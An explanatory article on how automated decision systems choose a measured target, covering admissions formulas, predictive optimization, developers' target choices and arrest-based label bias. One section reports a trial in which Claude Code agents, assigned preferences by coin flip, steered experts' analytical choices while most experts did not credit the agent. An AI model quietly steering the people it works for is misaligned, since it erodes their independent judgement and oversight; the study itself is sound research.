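# Choosing a Single Measured Outcome for Automated Decisions, and What It Leaves Out

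## Prediction targets and the decisions built on them

Courts, child protection agencies, hospitals, lenders and schools use statistical models to help them make decisions about individuals. These models use what an institution already knows about a person to estimate how likely that person is to have a particular outcome, such as an arrest, a missed court date, a large medical bill or a poor grade. Institutions record these outcomes, so models can be trained on them. But an institution's goals are usually broader than the outcome it records. A judge deciding whether to release or detain a defendant is trying to keep people safe and to treat the defendant justly, and an arrest record captures only part of that.

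The *goal* of a decision is its wider purpose, which often combines several aims. The *target*, or target variable, is the recorded outcome that the model predicts. A model can predict its target very well and still serve the goal badly.

### From goal to decision in university admissions

An admissions office wants students who will do well academically, and it also wants people with varied interests who will contribute to the institution. It may want to take account of hardship too. None of these goals can go into a model as it stands. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives scholastic achievement as an example of such a goal and college grade point average (GPA) as a stand-in for it. Achievement is a *construct*, a concept that nobody can record directly, and GPA is a *proxy*, a recorded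 quantity used in its place. The quantity the office chooses to predict, here GPA, is the model's *target*. Researchers call the work of turning a goal into a prediction task *problem formulation*, and much of the judgement happens at this stage, before anyone fits a model.

Next the office needs training records, one for each past student. Each record contains the student's test scores, school grades and other application data, together with the GPA the student went on to earn, which is called the *label*. A learning algorithm searches for the way of combining the application data that comes closest to reproducing the labels. Applying that combination to a new applicant gives a score, in this case a forecast GPA. When the outcome is a yes-or-no event, such as an arrest, the forecast is a probability, usually called a *risk score*. The office then sets a cut-off, perhaps at the level that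 exactly fills the available places, and admits everyone above it.

American law schools have a tool that comes close to this. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), fits a formula for each school that takes part in its studies:

predicted first-year average = *a* + *b* × LSAT score + *c* × undergraduate GPA

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* come from linear regression, which picks the values that minimize the sum of squared errors in predicting past students' grades. The data therefore determine the weights, so nobody has to argue for them. LSAC's *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* (2026) reports that the test's share of the weight averaged 63 percent across the 154 schools in the latest results and ranged from 42 to 83 percent.

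Test scores and college grades together have a correlation of 0.50 with first-year averages, which means they account for about a quarter of the variation in those averages at a typical school. The 0.50 covers only students who enrolled, because applicants the school turned away never earned grades there. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which outcomes exist only for people who received one of the possible decisions. LSAC estimates a correlation of 0.66 for the whole applicant pool, using a correction that assumes the pattern among enrolled students holds for everyone else. Earlier decisions also affect the labels that do exist, a problem called *decision dependency*. For example, a student's average can partly reflect the tutoring that the school chose to offer.

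### Three kinds of automation

Many automated decisions don't involve this kind of forecast, but people arguing about "algorithms" tend not to distinguish the different cases. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish them by what the institution is automating.

An automated decision system may apply a rule that people have already written, without using machine learning. For example, a benefits agency turns its eligibility policy into software, or an employer has a program reject applicants who lack a required qualification. The appeal is that the software applies the rule the same way every time, though programmers can mistranslate a policy or resolve its ambiguities themselves without saying so. The software also can't consider a fact it has no field for. The chapter gives the example of a system for allocating home carers that asked about foot problems, where the assessor recorded none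 for one person because that person was an amputee.

An institution may also automate human judgement that nobody ever wrote down as a rule, by training a model to reproduce past decisions. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2014) describes a system that the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used for PhD applications. It predicted from historical admissions data how likely the committee was to admit each new applicant, and it cut reviewers' time by at least 74 percent. The department began using it in 2013 and stopped in early 2020, according to Texas Standard's *UT quietly ends use of algorithm to evaluate computer science PhD applicants*. More recently, Virginia Tech trained a similar model to score essays, using past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric, as *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025)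 reports. The model replaces one of two human readers, and a second person steps in when the model and the human differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale.

A program built to imitate human decisions is judged by how closely it agrees with them, so it will copy their faults too. In an early case, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to screen applicants for interview and adjusted it until, by 1979, its gradings correlated 90 to 95 percent with the selection panel's. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. It also discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, stressed that the program had added no new bias and only reflected the bias already in the system.

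The remaining option is to learn a rule from what later happened to people, rather than from what earlier decision-makers decided about them. A lender looks at which past borrowers repaid, or a university at which past students earned high grades, and a computer finds which facts about a person predicted that result. It is the development of the rule that is automated, and a clerk could apply the rule by hand. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this *predictive optimization*.

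Most of the AI admissions tools that American colleges have recently announced do not predict applicants' grades. At Syracuse University, for example, AI does an initial review of transcripts, converting grades to a common scale and drafting a short summary, while staff make every admission decision, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*. The university that admits by predicted GPA is a simplified example, useful because each step is easy to see.

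### Arguing about criteria and arguing about the target

The usual alternative to a learned rule is a committee whose members discuss which facts about an applicant should count and how heavily, drawing on experience, evidence and their sense of what is fair. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare the two approaches using college admissions. A committee rarely states its goal and usually has more than one, but it can pursue several at once through the criteria it picks. For example, if it thinks need should matter, it can give need some weight. However, outsiders may struggle to work out why the committee chose its scheme, and the scheme may never achieve what the committee hoped for.

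Under predictive optimization, the office has to name a target and assume that it is a good proxy for the goal. The data then determine the weights, so most of what remains to debate is the target. The office gains a rule whose predictive accuracy it can measure and whose rationale is visible, which some researchers count as a reason to prefer an explicit target. But it loses flexibility, because the one quantity that the model predicts now has to account for athletic promise, leadership, unusual experience and financial need. The office can still remove an input it considers improper. It can also build a composite target from a weighted sum of several outcomes, though Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that composites soon become unwieldy and seldom get much debate.

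In the law school index, the approaches differ little in software but a great deal in reasoning. A school may accept the regression's weights or, according to LSAC's *Index Formula Reference Guide* (2022), enter its own percentages, supply its own formula, or have no index. A faculty that enters 50 percent for the test and 50 for college grades has made a judgement about criteria that others can ask it to defend. If it instead accepts the fitted weights, it has in effect decided that admission should select for first-year grades. The correlation of 0.50 does not help defend that decision, because it measures how well the formula predicts those grades, not whether they were the right thing to predict.

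Some vendors sell both approaches together. Liaison (2026), an admissions software company, announced a product that scores applicants against a rubric, which includes qualities such as leadership and resilience, and lets each institution set the weights. A companion product uses machine learning to predict which applicants are most likely to enrol. Predicting enrolment helps an institution fill a class, but an applicant's likelihood of enrolling may have little to do with their academic promise.

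### Predictive optimization and where it is in use

The fullest definition comes from Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, a critique that shares two authors with the textbook. A system counts if it uses machine learning, predicts a future outcome for individuals, and feeds those predictions into decisions about the same individuals. They test the definition on four imaginary admissions systems:

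- Software that admits anyone with a high enough test score and one extracurricular activity fails, because it involves no machine learning.
- A model trained on admissions officers' past decisions fails, because it mimics judgements and forecasts nothing.
- A model that ranks high schools by predicted college performance, so that the college can admit from the best of them, fails because it assesses schools and not applicants.
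- A model that predicts each applicant's GPA at the end of the first year qualifies.

They concede that the boundaries are unclear, because some models are nearly as simple as a hand-written formula, and a human decision-maker may treat the score as one consideration among several. The law school index is borderline in both respects.

To find out where such systems are in use, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages. These included the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", coverage from the international technology site Rest of World, relevant papers from a large machine learning conference, and competitions and datasets on Kaggle, which hosts prediction contests. They found 47 potential applications. These cover a wide range of uses but don't show how common the practice is, since an application could make the list because Kaggle had a dataset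 for it or an academic paper had proposed it. From the 47, they chose eight that were in real use, were documented well enough to examine, were widespread, and had serious consequences for the people affected. The table follows the summary on their project page.

| Tool and field | Construct | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, criminal courts | Pretrial risk | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear (a missed court date, whatever the reason) | Whether to release a defendant, or what bail to set |
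| Allegheny Family Screening Tool, child protection | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement or multiple referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue, hiring | Job performance | Job success after joining the firm | Whether to hire or interview further |
| Navigate, universities | Dropping out | Varies by school, for example graduation within four years | Whether to offer a student help |
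| Upstart, lending | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the person as high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| ImpactPro, health care | Medical risk | Health care costs | Whether to enrol a patient in a high-risk care programme |
| Velogica, life insurance | Insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to offer a policy, and at what price |

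The Facebook entry fits the definition awkwardly because its target is another person's assessment, which makes the model look more like an imitation of human judgement. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that when no objective record of the outcome exists, a model that seems to predict facts may be reproducing opinions.

Wang and colleagues level seven criticisms at these systems, and two of them concern targets. The first is target-construct mismatch. What developers can record nearly always differs from what they care about, so a model's accuracy in predicting the first overstates its accuracy in predicting the second. The other criticism is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody uses it for control. In the abstract of their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". The abstract of the 2024 journal version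 is milder. In it they say the practice "fail[s] on its own terms", but they still place the burden of evidence on developers.

### Four gaps between goal and decision

"The target is imperfect" can mean at least four things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A recorded outcome may differ from what it is meant to measure. A student's GPA rises with how much they learn and also with how many easy courses they take, so two students with the same GPA may have learned quite different amounts.

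Even if a university could measure learning perfectly, learning would be only part of its goal. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) point out in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that writing down an objective involves value judgements and can exclude some values entirely. An *omitted payoff* is something the decision-maker rightly cares about but the target doesn't record. For example, if a model predicts only grades, an applicant's likely contribution to campus life is an omitted payoff.

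Even if the target covered the entire goal, the prediction would not show what acting on it would change. Wang and colleagues imagine a student with a high predicted chance of dropping out who is planning to move to another city. Another student may be at risk because of failing grades. The model can give both students the same score, even though extra tutoring might keep the second enrolled and would probably do little for the first.

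A measure can become less informative once it is used to make decisions. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used software to score the writing quality of application essays, but later stopped. A spokesperson said applicants' widespread use of AI writing tools had made the ratings less useful, according to CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026). The essay rating was an input to a decision, not a prediction target, but the mechanism is the same. Good prose had become weaker evidence about the applicant. This may not be the only reason the university stopped, since it had also faced what Gecker described as a barrage of negative feedback from applicants, parents and students.

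## How developers pick the outcome to predict

People who build prediction tools usually start with records their institution already kept for billing, teaching or managing cases, and look for something in them that could stand in for the goal. A textbook account of measurement starts with a concept instead. For example, a researcher who wants to know how good children are at maths designs a test for that purpose.

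Samir Passi and Solon Barocas's *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) is an early, close study of how developers choose an outcome, based on an ethnography of a company's data science team. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues call it the most detailed study of how problem formulation happens in practice in *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025). The team kept revising its prediction task as it learned which data it could get and which outcomes it could predict. When the data for one outcome was unavailable, it moved to another. Passi and Barocas describe the process as a negotiation. An outsider who sees only the finished model won't know which other outcomes the team considered or why it dropped them.

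Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in late 2023, eight in education and seven in health care, to learn which considerations recur across projects. In each hour-long interview, participants first described a model they had worked on and how they had chosen its target. They then worked through an imaginary project, such as predicting which students were "academically at-risk". They chose among several recorded outcomes, saw how well a model could predict each one, and reconsidered their choice. The interviews are good evidence of how practitioners reason, but they can't show how common each practice is, because the researchers recruited from their own professional networks and most of the evidence is people's recollection of their own work.

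### What developers want from a target

Participants judged a possible target by five criteria:

- Validity is how well the target captures the construct the developer means to measure.
- Predictive performance is how closely a model's predictions match the recorded outcomes.
- Simplicity is how easy the target and model are to explain and maintain.
- Portability is how easily the same definition carries over to another institution or region.
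- Resource requirements are what the organization must spend to build the model and keep it running.

Developers often sacrificed validity for other considerations. At a large education company, the director of a data science team considered having an essay-scoring model predict several outcomes, which would have improved its validity. The team abandoned the idea because the code was "flakier" and schools throughout the country relied on the tool. A single outcome seemed good enough with some adjustments to the model and the user interface. A data scientist working on animal health used coarse veterinary information because not every clinic would have had more detailed records.

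Developers can have good reasons for these compromises. A developer at an online maths tutoring company rarely had proper test scores to check the company's models against, partly because school districts restricted data sharing. The developer would not have recommended more testing even if it had been possible, because tests take time out of an already crowded school calendar. The developer thought an imperfect measure was acceptable because the application wasn't high stakes, but said university admissions might call for a stricter standard.

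Participants were much less flexible about predictive performance. Several had hard cut-offs, and one would proceed with a project only if the model's AU-ROC reached 0.7. AU-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to one who didn't. An AU-ROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, a model of university dropout with an AU-ROC of 0.7 will rank a randomly chosen student who left as higher risk than a randomly chosen student who stayed 70 percent of the time.

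Guerdan and colleagues suggest that people are unwilling to compromise on performance because it comes as a single number, whereas judging validity means weighing several kinds of evidence. As a result, a team can reject a target much more easily for being hard to predict than for being the wrong thing to predict.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a university cares about learning and could predict either grades or attendance. Grades have a correlation of 0.8 with learning, and the model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.4 with grades. Attendance has a correlation of only 0.4 with learning, but it is easier to predict, and the forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with it. If each forecast is related to learning only through the outcome it predicts, multiplying the two correlations gives the forecast's correlation with learning:

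- grades: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- attendance: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Forecasts of grades are a better guide to learning, even though attendance looks like the better target on any test of predictive performance. The university can calculate the 0.4 and the 0.6 for its forecasts from its own records, but not how closely either outcome tracks learning, because nobody has recorded learning.

### Five ways to arrive at a target

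When a target fails one of the criteria, developers change it and reassess it. Guerdan and colleagues call this *bricolage*, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with whatever is available. They identify five strategies.

*Piggybacking* means adopting a target, or another part of the problem formulation, from an earlier project. One participant was developing a model to inform university admissions and suggested predicting whether a student's college GPA would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that outcome in similar systems. Precedent gave the participant a justification and a way to compare results with earlier work, but it doesn't show that 3.0 was a sensible cutoff. This target gives a student who averages 2.9 the same label as one who fails every course, and a student who averages 3.1 the same label as one with perfect grades. The model is therefore not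 trained to distinguish good students from exceptional ones.

One essay-scoring team adopted its field's most prominent performance measure, quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of marks and penalizes large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The model that did best on this measure predicted marks of two to five well but almost never awarded a six, the top mark. Some students responded by making 30 to 60 attempts at an essay to try to get a perfect score. The team eventually switched to a measure that gave up some accuracy so that students had a chance of getting a six.

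*Composing* means building one target out of several outcomes. A participant who wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new college students thought that grades alone would mix effort with other causes of success. The solution was to fit a model that predicted grades from standardized test scores, and to treat the gap as work ethic:

work ethic = actual GPA − GPA predicted from test scores

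A student whose grades fell short of what their test scores predicted was therefore counted as having a work ethic problem. Some evidence supported this interpretation. The participant taught an introductory class and found that students with low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework, and the predictions also correlated with who stayed enrolled and graduated. But the gap reflects everything that affects grades apart from what the tests measure. Illness, a part-time job or harsh grading at a school could lower a student's grades. Students with those problems might also be more likely to leave, so the correlation with graduation doesn't show that the model was measuring work ethic.

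*Swapping* means replacing the outcome altogether. A researcher building a model of health complications from diabetes began with a cardiovascular outcome, which proved hard to predict. The researcher switched to a measure of kidney function because it was strongly related to the biomarkers already in the dataset. Such a switch could improve the model's performance without making it more useful to a patient at risk of heart disease.

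The kidney outcome was also controversial because some of the biomarkers used as inputs were closely related to the outcome's definition. A model can then do well by recovering part of the definition, without forecasting much. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new prediction method, and said the concern would matter more if the model were going into a clinic. That distinction is reasonable, but a later team that reused the published kidney outcome could easily miss it.

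Developers use *bridging* when a better measure exists but is scarce. The maths tutoring company wanted to know whether rewriting its lessons helped children who struggled with reading, but it had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. Its data scientists trained a neural network to predict those scores from the way students interacted with an early lesson, and checked the predictions against the scores they had. They then used the network to identify students at other schools who probably struggled with reading, and found that the new content helped those students considerably. Unlike the other strategies, bridging lets developers directly estimate how far the stand-in departs from a more trusted measure. However, that estimate may not hold for other schools, because it comes only from those that shared their scores.

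*Refining* means making smaller corrections to a target's definition. Animal medicine lacks a disease classification as mature as the one for humans, and vets found it hard to say which recorded facts amounted to, for example, diabetes in a dog. The animal health data scientist wrote a rule for each disease, then worked with a vet to review clinical notes for animals that the rule had put in the wrong group. They might add a condition about white blood cell counts and check again, repeating the process for 20 to 30 rounds. The data scientist accepted the wrong label for 10 percent of diseases as long as the definition covered the main features of the disease.

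One participant abandoned a project that none of these changes would have fixed. The model predicted with good accuracy which patients in a general clinic had coeliac disease. But doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, while the clinic planned to run the model on everyone who came in. The team could not detect this problem, known as selective labels, from the AU-ROC because they had calculated it on the same tested patients. The participant found the flaw by thinking about how patients had ended up in the data.

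Other participants also considered more than the performance figures. In the imaginary exercise, one pointed out that a patient might spend twelve hours in an emergency department because it was crowded or short of staff, rather than because the patient was very ill. The essay-scoring director printed out essays and asked former teachers why each had received its mark. To test a model that highlighted relevant parts of medical records, another participant measured whether it saved clinicians time.

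These checks are partly at odds with an argument by Mussgnug, which Guerdan and colleagues discuss. Mussgnug holds that data scientists treat measurement problems as prediction problems and so avoid asking whether they are measuring the right thing. For instance, researchers speak of "predicting poverty" from satellite images when they are really trying to measure it. The interviews support the claim that many prediction tasks are really measurement problems, and that data scientists rely heavily on predictive performance. But participants also worried about validity, though they seldom used the formal vocabulary.

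### Why recorded outcomes tend to win

Developers tend to pick outcomes that an institution already records, because collecting a new one costs money and can take years. If a hospital wants to predict patients' health five years from now and has never measured it, the team must wait five years for its first labels, but the team can train a model on last year's bills immediately. The choice is narrower still for a tool that many hospitals or schools will use, because they must all record the outcome in roughly the same way.

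Choosing outcomes for predictive performance adds to the bias, because the inputs come from institutional records too. Past costs are likely to predict future costs well, and kidney biomarkers are likely to predict kidney function well. A patient's quality of life may depend on things that no hospital database contains, which makes it harder to predict even if someone has recorded it. Once one team has used a convenient outcome, the next team also has a reason to piggyback on that choice.

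Developers can do all of this without being careless about the goal. Guerdan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to insist that teams plan every target from theory, because improvising lets them find solutions they would not have planned, such as using an early maths lesson to gauge reading. They would rather give developers better support for comparing targets and testing their validity. This seems right for low-stakes analysis like the tutoring company's. It is less reassuring for bail or child protection, where the person harmed by a poor target usually has no part in choosing it.

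### Who else decides

Data scientists rarely choose the outcome alone. One participant built a model that estimated students' engagement with a learning product by combining several outcomes. Software engineers and product managers distrusted the model when it contradicted their belief that a new feature had worked, and they wanted to know what it was "actually measuring". They were easier to persuade with a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data". The participant thought the composite was more valid but didn't use such models in practice. The question about what the model measured was fair, but the product managers didn't ask it about the single outcome. In the veterinary project, by contrast, the vet's influence improved the target, because the data scientist could not have corrected the disease definitions alone.

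When an institution buys a finished product, the vendor may already have chosen the outcome to predict. The schools that used the essay-scoring tool had no say in whether it should predict one outcome or several. Some vendors leave part of the choice to the buyer. For example, the target of the student support tool Navigate varies by school. A public agency also influences the target indirectly, even if outside researchers build the model, because they can only predict events that its staff have recorded in its databases.

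Legislators can choose the general outcome that developers must predict. The First Step Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018, requires the Justice Department to assess every federal prisoner's risk of recidivism. The department's tool, PATTERN, predicts a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years of release. Its developers could debate which events should count as recidivism and over what period, but they could not choose to predict whether a person would find work or stable housing instead, even if they thought those outcomes mattered more.

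### AI agents and the choice of measure

Data scientists increasingly give their coding and analysis to AI agents. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. In the accompanying technical report, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe a randomized trial that tested this assumption using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

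Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, analysed data on an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. They had to decide whether the programme made farms more productive and recommend either extending it to all members or ending it. Along the way they made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

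| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Outcome measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost |
| Comparison method | Adjusting for differences in levels, or comparing changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms covered | All members, or only farms enrolled in the programme |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or farms in proportion to production |

For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour, and participants didn't know this. The agent made the best honest case for its assigned option. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report on the study, it was told not to distort the data and to give way if the evidence pointed in the other direction. Because the coin flip had no connection with which option was better, agents with no influence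 would have matched the participants' choices about 50 percent of the time. Without the coin flip, experts and agents might have agreed often just because both recognized the better option.

Participants chose the option the agent favoured in 86 percent of the analytical decisions, which means that the agent's favouring an option raised the probability of choosing it by 72 percentage points. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) also notes that the rate was highest for the outcome measure, at 92 percent. It was 90 percent for weighting, 82 percent for the comparison method and 81 percent for the farms covered. Participants who had already taken a side switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent favoured the other option, compared with 6 percent when it agreed with them.

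The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Obozrevatel reports that 54 percent of participants backed extending the programme when the agent favoured doing so, compared with 36 percent when it favoured the opposite. That gap falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069). By this stage participants could compare numerical results with a threshold, a productivity gain of 3 to 4 percent. But the earlier choices had helped produce those results. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 percent of recommendations using only the preferences that coin flips had assigned to the agent on the analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time.

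Participants' accounts gave little sign of this. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A reviewer who asks a developer why a model predicts one outcome rather than another may therefore get a sincere, sensible explanation that came from the software.

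Both options were defensible every time, so it would be wrong to count all this agreement as error. The researchers also made the agents' preferences deliberately strong, so the influence in everyday work may be weaker. Using an agent may also have benefits. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report on the study, another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. But the 11 had less experience on average, so the difference may have little to do with the agent.

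Choosing between yield per hectare and yield per operating cost is much like choosing a prediction target, although the participants were evaluating a programme rather than building a risk score. If many developers take advice from the same model, they could converge on the same outcome, as they do through piggybacking, but there would be no earlier project to cite or criticize. Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to state each choice openly and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The trial did not test such instructions, which would work only for choices that the agent recognizes as choices. Zhang and Coston found that language models building risk models without guidance often overlook how past decisions affect recorded outcomes.

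## Arrests, missed court dates and health spending as stand-ins

An institution records an event only when someone notices it and has a reason to write it down. Arrest records therefore omit crimes that nobody reports, and health spending omits illnesses that nobody treats. Labels taken from such records contain *measurement error*, the difference between the recorded value and the true one.

Measurement error does little damage when each label equals the true value plus an error unrelated to the model's inputs, such as a clerk's typing mistakes. Over many records these errors average out to a constant. A model trained on the labels then makes the forecasts it would have made from the true values, all shifted by the same amount, so it still ranks people in the same order. The error is more harmful when labels run too low or too high for particular kinds of people and the inputs help to identify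 those people, because the model then learns the error along with the truth. Researchers call this *label bias*, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't remove it.

### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime if released. Tools such as COMPAS predict whether the police will arrest the defendant again. If the police never arrest the wrong person and nobody commits more than one offence, the two are related like this:

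P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence)

The last term is the chance that an offence leads to an arrest. Suppose 20 percent of people in each of two neighbourhoods will offend. Police patrol one heavily and make an arrest for 30 percent of offences there, but for 15 percent in the other.

- heavily policed: 0.20 × 0.30 = 6 percent
- lightly policed: 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 percent

A perfect predictor of arrest would rate people in the heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as risky, although they are no more likely to offend. Checking the forecasts against later arrests would not expose the problem, because the forecasts would be right. Equal scores can also mislead. If offending in the heavily policed neighbourhood fell to 10 percent, people in both places would have a 3 percent chance of arrest, even though those in the less policed neighbourhood would be twice as likely to offend.

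The gap between arrest records and actual offending varies with the crime. The case for bias against minorities is strongest for offences that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic offences. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) describes ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for these. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites two examples. In Seattle, Katherine Beckett and colleagues used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, then compared the results with arrests. Because police concentrated on certain areas, they arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than White people who did the same. William Cai and colleagues measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that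 the number of speeding tickets differed between neighbourhoods even after they adjusted for how much people sped.

Many researchers trust arrests for violence more than other arrests, partly because police have less discretion over whether to make them. Some therefore test risk tools only against arrests for violence. Fogliato and colleagues examined whether this trust is justified, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White, and calculated how often an incident led to an arrest.

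| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For robbery and assault, police were considerably more likely to arrest a White offender than a Black one, the reverse of the gap in drug policing.

Much of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54 percent and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5 percent of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders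 far more than the rate for White offenders.

A risk tool trained on data from both cities would inherit this difference. If 20 percent of the defendants released in each city committed one simple assault that the police knew about, the records would show re-arrest rates of 10.8 percent in Nashville and 5.2 percent in Memphis. The tool would underestimate reoffending by the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis. Fogliato and colleagues expect a similar error for sex offenders, because only about a quarter of rapes lead to an arrest, compared with about half of aggravated assaults. A judge could treat a sex offender too leniently as a result.

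Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving less serious violence when the victims are Black, or residents may have learned to distrust the police and so cooperate less with them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the variation may also come from how agencies report incidents, since an agency that leaves out incidents without an arrest will appear to have a high arrest rate. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each incident, the remaining association between the offender's race and arrest was small for assault and larger for robbery. Its size and sometimes its direction changed depending on which incidents they analysed, so they drew no conclusion about the causal effect of race.

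The FBI data also cover only incidents known to police. In a national survey, victims said that police had learned of only about two in five violent victimizations in 2019. The arrest rates in the table are therefore probably higher than the rates for all violent crime.

A tool that predicts re-arrest for any offence, as COMPAS does, combines offences for which arrests probably overstate Black people's share of offending with others for which they may understate it. Whether arrests overstate or understate that share overall depends on the mix of offences. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) developed a method for estimating the offending that arrest records miss. In an earlier conference poster, Zilka (2022) reported that among people with the same low risk score, the estimated crime rate was lower on average for Black people than for White people. Among people with high scores, the results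 were mixed and depended heavily on assumptions about how reliable arrests are.

In their review *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) found that most tests for racial bias in risk assessment tools treat arrests as an unbiased measure of crime. They found little research on how much bias arrest records pass on to the tools' scores, despite a large literature on racial differences in arrest. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that re-arrest equals reoffending, but it doesn't support a single correction that developers could apply to every tool.

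### Why extra inputs can make a biased label worse

Developers often give a model every input they have, expecting useful information to improve the forecasts and the algorithm to ignore the rest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this can backfire when the label is biased.

Arrests are usually an input to a criminal risk score as well as its target. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, one in a heavily policed neighbourhood where 30 percent of offences lead to an arrest, and the other in a lightly policed neighbourhood where 15 percent do. Three arrests correspond to about 10 offences in the first neighbourhood and about 20 in the second, so the person from the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably offended less. If past behaviour is a guide to future behaviour, and the neighbourhood itself has little effect on offending, that person is also less likely to offend again.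 But heavier policing still makes them more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests will therefore use information about the neighbourhood to raise that person's score when it should lower it.

The general result compares two models that both learn from the biased label. Let Y be the true outcome, X the inputs that both models use, and Z an extra input. Write F for the forecast made from X alone, and G for the forecast made from X and Z together. The proof comes down to this equation for the change in average squared error when the developer adds Z:

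E[(G − Y)²] − E[(F − Y)²] = E[Var(G | X)] − 2 × E[Cov(G, Y | X)]

The variance is the amount by which Z spreads out the forecasts of people who are otherwise alike. It can't be negative, so it can only add error. The covariance shows whether the forecasts move in the same direction as the truth when Z changes. Including Z improves the forecasts only if they do, and by enough to outweigh the extra spread. A simpler rule applies when the forecast is linear in Z: a developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the truth, or the reverse. When the label's error is unrelated to the inputs, the usual advice holds and extra information does no harm.

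Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on data from 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They trained one model to predict re-arrest from age and number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows which of these people reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The model without location predicted simulated reoffending better whenever people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the model with location did better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

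A court can't use the simulation to work out which of these assumptions is true. A developer can calculate how location relates to arrests, but needs outside evidence or judgement about how it relates to crime. Including location will improve results on standard performance tests either way, because they measure success at predicting arrests.

### Missed court dates and flight

Courts also worry that defendants will flee before trial, and they use records of failure to appear to measure this risk. Some people who miss a court date have left the area, but others forgot, fell ill, or couldn't get time off work. In *Defining Flight Risk* (2018), the law professor Lauryn Gouldin argues for separating true flight from two kinds of local non-appearance: absconding, in which a person stays nearby but avoids the court, and absences that put little burden on the court. Pretrial risk tools don't make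 these distinctions.

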